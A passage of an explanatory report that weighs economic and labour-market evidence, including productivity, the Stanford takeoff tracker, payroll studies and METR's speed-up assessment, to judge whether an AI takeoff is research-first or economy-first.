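If the whole economy were at the bottom of such a curve, weak productivity growth would be a sign of heavy investment in new ways of working. But growth would also be weak if AI weren't much use. We can distinguish the two explanations only over time, by seeing whether the firms that reorganised earliest pull ahead of the rest. Brynjolfsson argued in February that the upswing had begun. Productivity growth of 2.1 percent in the third quarter doesn't refute this, but a strong upswing should have produced more.

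### Weak links

Output can also respond weakly because the remaining human work holds it back. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks are "weak links", meaning that all are necessary and doing one extremely well can't make up for doing another slowly. For example, a hospital with instant, perfect diagnosis still needs people to turn patients over in bed.

To see how much this matters, they suppose that AI does some set of tasks with infinite productivity and everything else stays the same. If the tasks now account for a share s of GDP, total output is multiplied by

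(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how well one task can make up for another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5, which makes the exponent equal to one. Automating software perfectly, with s at 2 percent, then adds about 2 percent to GDP. Automating all cognitive work, with s at one third, adds 50 percent.

The second result is very sensitive to σ. It falls to 14 percent if σ is 0.25 and rises to 238 percent if σ is 0.75. The calculation also leaves out anything the displaced workers go on to produce. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and be just as productive there, output of those tasks would also rise by half, and the total gain would be 125 percent instead of 50. Office workers would need time to retrain as electricians, so the gain in the first few years would probably be closer to 50 percent.

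Jones and Tonetti then simulate the economy from 2020 onwards, with AI gradually taking over tasks in both production and research. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but so slowly that by 2040 output is only 4 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, too little to notice among ordinary data revisions. By 2060 the gain is 19 percent.

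Output per person follows nearly the same path for the first 75 years in two versions of the simulation. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive. In the other, people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year. If the model is right, we can't tell from GDP figures from the 2020s whether AI will one day automate the whole economy.

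The result depends on AI continuing the pattern of past automation. Jones and Tonetti set their model to match the US economy since 1950, when machines improved about 5 percentage points a year faster than workers. They also try a one-time increase of 25 percent in research productivity. In the research loops that Chan and colleagues describe, the pace of research rises tenfold in under two years, far outside the range Jones and Tonetti consider. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT how much of each industry's work machines had already taken over.

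Similar reasoning gives a very different answer when automation is faster. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what several rates of AI progress would mean for the US by 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Weak links therefore explain why partial automation has small effects, but they don't guarantee slow growth if AI takes over task after task within a few years.

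### Benefits that GDP leaves out

GDP values most goods at the price people pay, so a free chatbot that saves someone an afternoon adds almost nothing to GDP. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the annual US consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion by early 2026.

The consumer benefits missing from GDP are equal to only about 0.55 percent of it. If they had all built up over three years, counting them would have raised annual growth by less than 0.2 percentage points. They are currently too small to be hiding an economy-first takeoff, though they could become more important as free services improve.

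Falling prices cause a different error. In many services, statisticians can't count output directly, so they estimate it from revenue. Suppose an accountant uses AI to prepare twice as many tax returns and halves the fee. Revenue stays the same, so output seems unchanged too unless the statisticians notice the fall in price. Soto and colleagues also warn that AI's contribution can be credited to the wrong industry, because businesses that buy AI use it to make something else. The gain may then appear in the figures for banking or retail, with nothing to connect it to AI.

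### Nordhaus's tests and the Takeoff Tracker

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the world was approaching an economic singularity, in which advances in computing and AI make economic growth keep accelerating. He proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was "not near". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab built on his tests to create a Takeoff Tracker, now called the Transformation Tracker, which it updates monthly. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains which of the six tests it kept.

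| Nordhaus's test | In the tracker? | Reading on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labour | No, too hard to estimate regularly | |
| Productivity growth is rising | Yes | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No, could point either way | |
| Computers and software make up more of the capital stock | Yes, on three measures | Mild on two, strong on one |
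| More productivity growth is missing from the accounts | No, but planned | |

Most of the other tests build on the first. As in the economic loop, growth speeds up once machines can fully replace workers, and capital's share of income then rises towards 100 percent.

The fourth test is ambiguous because its result could change during a takeoff. If companies build data centres long before the economy makes full use of them, capital grows faster than output at first. Later, when each machine can produce much more, output would grow faster.

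The lab added several measures of its own, including output growth, real interest rates and electricity generation. Trammell and Korinek show that machines could build more machines and drive rapid growth while labour's share of income stayed constant, if consumer goods still needed human work in a particular way. The capital share alone could miss this case, so the lab also traces how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital across the whole supply chain. That share would be 100 percent in a fully automated chain, but it has been flat or slightly falling.

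The lab first estimates how each measure behaved from the late 1990s to 2019. It then simulates how the measure might have moved afterwards if it had levelled off in 2010, and compares the simulations with the real figures. A real value higher than 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. A value in the lowest fifth would count against a takeoff.

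On 1 July 2026, two of the 12 indicators showed strong evidence of transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists two strong, three mild and seven neutral for May. Only real interest rates had changed category since the lab's earlier edition of *Tracking the economic singularity*. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

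Six readings are positive, while we would expect two or three by chance if nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent. But several indicators overlap, and the method counts a steady rise since 2010 as evidence even if AI didn't cause it. Both strong readings come from such rises. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets were rising well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and have continued to rise.

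The positive readings also concern the economy's composition and borrowing costs, while output growth, labour productivity and total factor productivity are all neutral. The US is accumulating computers and software and generating somewhat more electricity, but it isn't yet getting unusual growth from them. The GDP figures follow the same pattern, as AI has made a clear difference to investment but little to productivity.

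Real interest rates are the indicator most likely to move early in a research-first takeoff. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Rates could rise before output does if savers expect the surge. Heavy borrowing by companies to build data centres could also raise rates, so a small rise would be hard to interpret.

The growth measures would be slow to react even in an economy-first takeoff, because the tracker averages each one over a year. If output growth doubled overnight from 2 to 4 percent, the average would reach only 3 percent after six months. The third quarter's 4.3 percent growth will also make little difference, because its average with the previous three quarters is only 2.2 percent.

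## Jobs and wages

In an economy-first takeoff, AI would change hiring and pay in many occupations years before capabilities surged. In a research-first takeoff, it would at first affect few people outside software and AI research. In late 2026, US employers are hiring fewer young people for a range of office jobs exposed to AI, including programming, but there is no broad loss of work. These effects are larger than a purely research-first takeoff would produce, and far smaller than we would see if an economy-first takeoff were well under way.

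### Few occupations or many

Upheaval among programmers would barely change national statistics. If one worker in 80 were a programmer and AI eliminated a fifth of programmers' jobs in a year, the unemployment rate would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point, even if none of those who lost their jobs found other work.

Programming jobs might not decline. If AI lets each programmer do twice as much work and the price of software halves, employment depends on how much more software customers buy. It falls by a quarter if they buy 1.5 times as much and rises by a quarter if they buy 2.5 times as much.

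In an economy-first takeoff, the jobs of clerks, accountants, sales staff and support agents would change within a few years, and those of drivers and warehouse workers might follow. Other occupations, such as electricians, would grow. Unemployment could stay low if people changed jobs quickly, so a fast change in the mix of occupations would be a better sign of this takeoff than unemployment.

### Why wages could rise and then fall

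Suppose a product sells for $200 and takes ten hours of work to make, one hour on each of ten tasks. If we ignore equipment costs, employers can pay $20 an hour. AI then learns the tasks one by one, and does an hour's worth of any task it has learned for $4.

| Tasks AI can do | Hours of human work per product | Cost of AI per product | Most an employer could pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0 | $20 |
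| 5 | 5 | $20 | $36 |
| 9 | 1 | $36 | $164 |
| 10 | 0 | $40 | $4 |

Wages rise as long as making the product still requires people, because each hour of their work brings in more money than before. Once AI can do every task, a person's work is worth no more to the employer than the same work done by AI.

In practice, wages would not rise nearly as high as $164, because the example assumes that everyone can do the last task, that equipment is free and that customers will buy ten times as many products at the old price. Wages could also start falling earlier, for instance if displaced workers moved into the few remaining tasks faster than demand for those tasks grew.

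Either ordering could produce this rise and fall, so the direction of wages at any one moment doesn't show which one is happening. The speed would probably differ. In an economy-first takeoff, AI might learn one task a year, and pay for the remaining work could rise for most of a decade. In a research-first takeoff, wages would look ordinary while AI companies automated their own research, and AI might then go from two tasks to ten within a year or two. Many employers review pay only once a year, so wages could begin to fall before most workers had received a raise.

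### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of an early effect on jobs comes from US payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

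From the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 until June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

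Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, according to records of Claude use. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. This difference makes AI a more plausible cause, because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously affect the two groups of occupations differently.

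The effect on the whole labour market is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall and nobody found another job, the missing jobs would be at most about 1.2 percent of the total.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Their data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, and employers may be slow to change salaries. Opposite effects could also be cancelling out, an idea they take from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. For example, accountants' pay may rise if AI takes over their data entry, because the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people can do it. Their pay may fall if AI instead takes over the difficult tax questions,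 because more people can do the data entry that remains.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Young office workers faced other problems in these years. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may have made employers less willing to take on beginners and more willing to send work abroad.

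To test some of these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjustment | Growth in most exposed occupations relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
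| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The same three economists had argued this in a February reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office employers.

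Leaving out computer occupations also hardly changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller, so over-hiring in technology is unlikely to be the main cause. These results are the most useful for telling the two orderings apart, because they mean hiring is weak beyond software too.

Education is a harder problem, since adjusting for it halves the gap. If graduates' jobs suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller gap is closer to AI's real effect. But AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

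The timing also complicates attributing the decline to AI. AI-exposed occupations boomed relative to others early in the pandemic, then began to lose ground in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. They have since lost about 30 percentage points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the boom, returning exposed occupations to about their pre-pandemic position by late 2022. The other 17 came later, when a simple return to normal should already have ended.

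The size of the gap may also be specific to the sampled firms, which are larger than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in a national survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found similar jobs at firms outside the sample, so we can't apply the 19 percent shortfall to the whole country.

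### Studies that find little effect

Because the ADP firms are anonymous, nobody can check which of them adopted AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) were able to check adoption in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and similar workers who didn't use chatbots.

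The results rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the US, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If AI were replacing beginners, we would expect a larger fall at the workplaces that encouraged its use.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline in young people's jobs, but it has two weaknesses. The records end in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. A comparison between adopters and non-adopters can also miss harm that affects both groups. For example, an employer that hasn't adopted AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon.

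Humlum and Vestergaard did find large changes in the work itself. Most chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written. Users were also more likely to change occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other workers, but too few switched to affect average earnings.

US studies of new graduates seem to conflict. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a monthly household survey and found no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who said they wanted a job but whom the official rate leaves out. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau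 working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI.

Both findings could be correct. Fairlie and Wu looked at recent graduates as a group, while the Census Bureau figures cover the most exposed subjects. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries, and a computer science graduate who works in a shop still counts as employed. Some graduates may have gone on to further study, so they wouldn't be counted as unemployed either.

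*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse of the payroll pattern. Across 321 occupations, heavy AI use was associated with a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. But the decline was largest among service workers, at 24.3 percent, and there was no significant effect among top earners. This is odd because AI has been most useful in well-paid office work. Low-paid workers got unusually large raises after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could produce the same pattern.

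The Yale Budget Lab's October analysis found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment in the wider US workforce, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This doesn't rule out an effect on a group as small as young people in jobs exposed to AI.

### Layoffs blamed on AI and construction jobs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). This is about 5,000 a month in an economy with roughly 160 million jobs.

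The count is too low in one respect, because it leaves out companies that freeze hiring or don't replace people who leave. Human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute. But the count may also be too high, because a company that hired too many people or expects weak sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient.

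The monthly figures suggest that blaming AI for job cuts goes in and out of fashion. Lichtenberg cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. Models improved over those five months and more businesses used them, so automation can hardly have fallen by 97 percent. Employers now cite market and economic conditions more often than AI.

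Companies may have made some of these layoffs to free up money for AI, not because AI now does the work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, said in April that even where AI isn't replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs is going to AI. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres adds to the investment boom without automating the work those staff did.

As of June, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing employment by a net of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. This estimate doesn't depend on the reasons companies give for job cuts. In a Goldman Sachs interview, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs gave a range of 10,000 to 15,000 and called this a fairly narrow shock. At 11,000 a month, the loss over a year is less than 0.1 percent of US jobs.

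Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employment is 319,000 jobs above the normal trend since 2022. The layoffs can't sensibly be subtracted from this figure, because they are a count of announcements rather than an estimate of how far employment differs from a trend. Much of the construction work will end when the buildings are finished. Like the rest of the building boom, these jobs do little to distinguish a research-first takeoff from an economy-first one, although they keep total employment up while hiring elsewhere is weak.

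### Weak hiring and unemployment

US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when economists had expected them to grow by 90,000, according to Lichtenberg. Unemployment can stay low despite weak hiring if few people lose their jobs, or if fewer people look for work, for example because immigration has fallen. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects recessions to remain the main cause of changes in unemployment, even if AI disrupts many occupations.

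The unemployment rate also depends on how quickly AI displaces people. Goldman projects that AI could displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If each of them needs six months to find another job, displacement spread over ten years would add about half a percentage point to unemployment during that time, while the same displacement over two years would add about 2.3 points.

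Companies might concentrate AI layoffs in downturns. Briggs finds that they have historically saved automation layoffs for these periods, when they are cutting staff anyway. Low unemployment during an expansion is therefore only modest evidence that AI can't yet replace many workers. Displaced workers may also struggle to find new jobs. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that finding a job takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over are affected most. Experience may help people keep an exposed job without sparing them a long search if they lose it.

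### Customer service and labour's share of income

Customer service is a good place to look for effects beyond software because it employs many people and AI has been able to do some of the work for years. Goldman sees a drag on employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied show a substantial decline in early-career employment in customer support.

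A fall in US call-centre jobs could have causes other than AI. Companies may have moved call centres to cheaper countries, over-hired during the pandemic, or steered customers to ordinary websites and apps. US figures alone can't separate automation from offshoring, since both remove American jobs. Worldwide call-centre employment would be a better guide, because offshoring by itself would leave the global total about the same.

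In a rapid economy-first takeoff, many of the sales and office jobs that displaced agents might move into would be disappearing too.

Labour's share of income is a broader measure but even harder to interpret. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing GDP.

Full automation would push labour's share of gross income towards zero, but a fall of a few tenths of a point can happen without automation. If profits and other capital income rise by $250 billion in a $31 trillion economy and pay stays the same, labour's share drops from 50 to 49.6 percent. Higher profits at chipmakers could account for some of that rise in capital income. Gross income also includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses with age, so a boom in chips that wear out or become obsolete within a few years lowers labour's share even if nobody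 is paid less.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab observes that capital's share of income has also been on a long upward trend, so a sharp break from that trend would be stronger evidence of an economy-first takeoff than another small rise. But a research-first takeoff could also cause a sharp break if a few AI companies and their suppliers earned enormous profits while most jobs stayed the same.

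### Which signs separate the orderings

The best labour-market guide to whether a takeoff is research-first or economy-first is how widely AI's effects on jobs spread, and Goldman's reports suggest that they are spreading. In August, the bank described them as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, it saw them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Goldman also finds that industries with more AI use have weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment, but AI may not be the cause, because these industries differ from others in many ways.

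Three further changes would make the case for an economy-first takeoff much stronger. Experienced workers in exposed occupations would start to fall behind, as young workers have, but the US payroll records show no sign of this so far. Employers that use AI heavily would cut back on exposed jobs more than similar employers that don't, which has not appeared in the Danish records. The effects would also reach occupations outside the office, and there is little evidence of that yet.

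A lack of broad effects on jobs and wages is much weaker evidence for a research-first takeoff, because employment would look the same if AI were making no unusual progress. Job losses among programmers are weak evidence too, since either type of takeoff could cause them, and so could a slump in the technology industry.

Hiring of beginners is probably the earliest of these signs, because an employer can leave a vacancy unfilled long before it is ready to lay anyone off. The data are also available fairly quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published June payroll figures in August, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard's analysis of records up to December 2024 appeared in March 2026. Unemployment figures come out every month, but if employers wait for a recession before they automate, the unemployment rate may not change until years after AI could do the work.

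A recession would make all of these signs harder to interpret, since employers would cut jobs exposed to AI along with other jobs and might blame AI for both. The recovery would be more informative, because if AI had replaced the workers, employers would leave the exposed jobs unfilled even after sales returned to normal.

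## Weighing the signs together

Observers can't tell from any single indicator whether a takeoff is research-first or economy-first, so they have to combine several. They can weigh each one using a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other.

An observation helps to tell a research-first takeoff from an economy-first one only if it is much more likely in one than in the other. Suppose an AI company announces that AI writes 90 percent of its code. If 95 percent of leading companies could truthfully announce this in a research-first takeoff, and 90 percent could in an economy-first takeoff, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06. The announcement therefore barely helps to tell the two apart, however dramatic it sounds.

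The ratio multiplies the observer's starting odds. Someone who considers the two orderings equally likely starts with odds of 1:1. An observation with a ratio of 4 in favour of research-first raises those odds to 4:1, which is an 80 percent probability of research-first.

### What each ordering predicts

| Indicator | Research-first | Economy-first | Delay | Who can see it | How well it separates the two |
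|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of algorithmic progress | Speeds up first | Speeds up later, as compute grows | Weeks to months | Company staff, invited evaluators | Well |
| Use of AI agents by research staff | Very high | High | Days | Company staff | Poorly |
| Division of compute | Shifts towards research | Mostly serves customers | Days to months | Company staff, sometimes investors | Fairly well |
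| Public tests on checkable tasks | Improve faster early on | Improve faster after compute grows | Months, or longer if companies withhold models | Anyone | Fairly well |
| Tests of paid work | Lag behind checkable tasks | Improve before the general trend steepens | Months | Anyone | Fairly well |
| AI company revenue | Grows, but may slow if chips move to research | Grows fast for years | About three months | Investors, often the public | Poorly |
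| Productivity | Ordinary until after the surge | Rises years before the surge | Years | Anyone | Poorly while flat, well if it rises strongly |
| Jobs and wages | Change mainly in software at first | Change in many occupations | Months to years | Anyone | Poorly while changes are small, well if they spread |

Observers can learn little from ordinary productivity growth because people with very different views of AI expect it. Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the AI boom won't show up in productivity until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10 percent extremely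 unlikely. If they are right, a capability surge could be well advanced before output looked unusual, and a full economy-first takeoff might not happen in those years.

### A worked example

This example uses three observations: models at one AI company are improving twice as fast as before, productivity growth is ordinary ("flat" for short), and AI companies' revenue is growing fast. The probabilities are illustrative and don't come from data.

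Doubled progress has a probability of 0.8 in a research-first takeoff. It still has a probability of 0.2 in an economy-first takeoff, because a new training method could speed up progress under either ordering. The ratio of 4 favours research-first. Flat productivity has a probability of 0.8 under research-first and 0.5 under economy-first, where adoption may not have spread far yet, so its ratio is 1.6. Fast revenue growth has a probability of 0.7 under research-first and 0.9 under economy-first. Its ratio of 0.78 slightly favours economy-first.

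combined ratio = 4 × 1.6 × 0.78 ≈ 5

The probability of a research-first takeoff rises from even odds to 83 percent. Nearly all of the increase comes from what happened inside the company. The two public observations alone would raise the probability only to 55 percent.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent under each hypothesis, which may not be true. If progress doubles inside a company during an economy-first takeoff, it probably does so early, before most employers have adopted AI, when productivity is also more likely to be flat. If the probability of flat productivity in those cases is 0.8 instead of 0.5, flat productivity no longer favours research-first, and the combined ratio falls to 3.1.

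Observers can also easily count the same evidence twice. METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company's staff polls and its own estimates of the speed-up all describe one company over roughly the same months. If an observer treated the polls as a separate observation with a ratio of 4, the combined ratio would be 20 and the probability of research-first would be 95 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related criticism that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace.

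The observed speed-up might also be a weaker sign than it looks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If effective labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and 55 percent of that is 44 percent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

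Some of the extra compute would still be an indirect effect of AI. But a company with booming sales could also buy it in an economy-first takeoff, which might raise the probability of doubled progress under that ordering from 0.2 to 0.4. The true speed-up could also be smaller. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3. A speed-up that small might have a probability of 0.9 under research-first and 0.6 under economy-first.

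| Assumption | Combined ratio | Probability of research-first |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 5.0 | 83% |
| Flat productivity adds nothing | 3.1 | 76% |
| Extra research compute makes doubled progress 0.4 likely under economy-first | 2.5 | 71% |
| The real speed-up is 1.3 times | 1.9 | 65% |
| The real speed-up is 1.3 times and flat productivity adds nothing | 1.2 | 54% |

### Starting beliefs

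People who agree on every ratio can still reach different conclusions. With a combined ratio of 5, someone who began at 20 percent for research-first ends at 55 percent, and someone who began at 80 percent ends at 95 percent. With a ratio of 1.2, they end at 23 and 82 percent, almost where they started.

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) uses this point to explain a persistent disagreement. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median was 25 percent among experts and 5 percent among superforecasters. After the two groups read each other's arguments, the experts' median stayed the same and the superforecasters' fell to 2.5 percent. In a follow-up,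 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case, and their forecasts didn't converge either. The article concludes that the arguments are weak evidence, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with.

The worked example also leaves out the possibility that no takeoff is under way. Suppose an observer initially gives no takeoff a probability of 80 percent and each ordering 10 percent. Suppose also that, without a takeoff, the probability of seeing doubled progress is 0.1, flat productivity 0.9 and fast revenue growth 0.4. After the three observations, research-first is at 54 percent, no takeoff at 35 and economy-first at 11. Research-first is still five times as likely as economy-first, but its probability is well below the 83 percent it gets when only the two orderings are compared. A figure from that comparison is the probability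 of research-first if one of the two orderings is happening.

### Patterns that mislead

An economy-first takeoff can look research-first early on. Suppose AI can do work worth 10 percent of GDP and cuts the cost of that work by 30 percent, so that full adoption would raise output by about 3 percent. If employers accounting for 5 percent of that work adopt AI in the first year, 15 percent by the second and 40 percent by the third, output is 0.15 percent higher after one year, 0.45 percent after two and 1.2 percent after three. Only the third year's gain would be easy to notice. Meanwhile, AI companies could have spent their growing revenue on experiments that sped up model improvement. An observer would then see all three signs from the worked example, and could tell the difference sooner from adoption figures and the share of compute that serves customers than from productivity.

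An acceleration that stays narrow would also look like the start of a research-first takeoff, and some evidence from late 2026 supports this reading. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work. Naam adds that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could do reliably grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. To rule out a narrow acceleration, observers would need to see progress on messy work speed up too.

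An investment boom can produce some of the same signs when neither loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and training compute each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If investors fund a 27-fold increase in training compute one year, effective compute grows 81-fold, as much as in two normal years. Models improve twice as fast without any help from AI, while construction raises GDP and leaves productivity flat. If investors then stop increasing their spending, both progress and GDP growth slow. METR's finding about training compute makes this an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's speed-up, but observers of other companies seldom have the data to rule it out.

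Both loops can also run at once, and the ratios are then misleading in a different way. Suppose productivity growth in the worked example had been strong instead of flat. Strong growth has a probability of 0.2 under research-first and 0.5 under economy-first, a ratio of 0.4. The combined ratio becomes 1.2, and the probability of research-first ends at 55 percent. An observer might conclude that the evidence was weak, even though there were strong signs of both loops. Adding a third hypothesis, in which research and the economy accelerate together, fixes this because doubled progress and strong productivity growth would both be likely under it.

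### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* shows how much one report can change experienced forecasters' estimates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their AI 2027 scenario with events and found that the measurable trends were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but the uplift to AI research was behind. At that overall pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

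In August, the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. After METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the assessment implied a speed-up of 1.7 times, five months earlier than in the scenario.

All of them now think that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They call this a superhuman AI researcher. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The METR report was the biggest reason for the change, but they also used several methods to estimate when it would arrive.

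| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the change in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming software progress can sustain its own acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
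| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The first four methods don't allow for further speed-ups from automation, so their forecasts may be too conservative. However, most of the methods use data from Anthropic over the same short period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be. The February date is also fragile. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, its forecasts moved later.

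When a result is this unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. Suppose an assessment like METR's would show a speed-up this large 90 percent of the time if it were real and 15 percent of the time if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of 6. Someone who trusted the model's 4 percent would give the speed-up a 20 percent chance of being real, while someone who had started at 30 percent would give it a 72 percent chance.

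Lifland and colleagues decided that their model had been wrong but were not sure why. That is reasonable, since they had METR's evidence and many doubts about their own assumptions. But the new dates depend on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. If Anthropic's overall speed-up was 1.3 times, the part due to AI was only about 1.2 times, and much of the case for 2027 disappears.

### METR's pilot forecasting study

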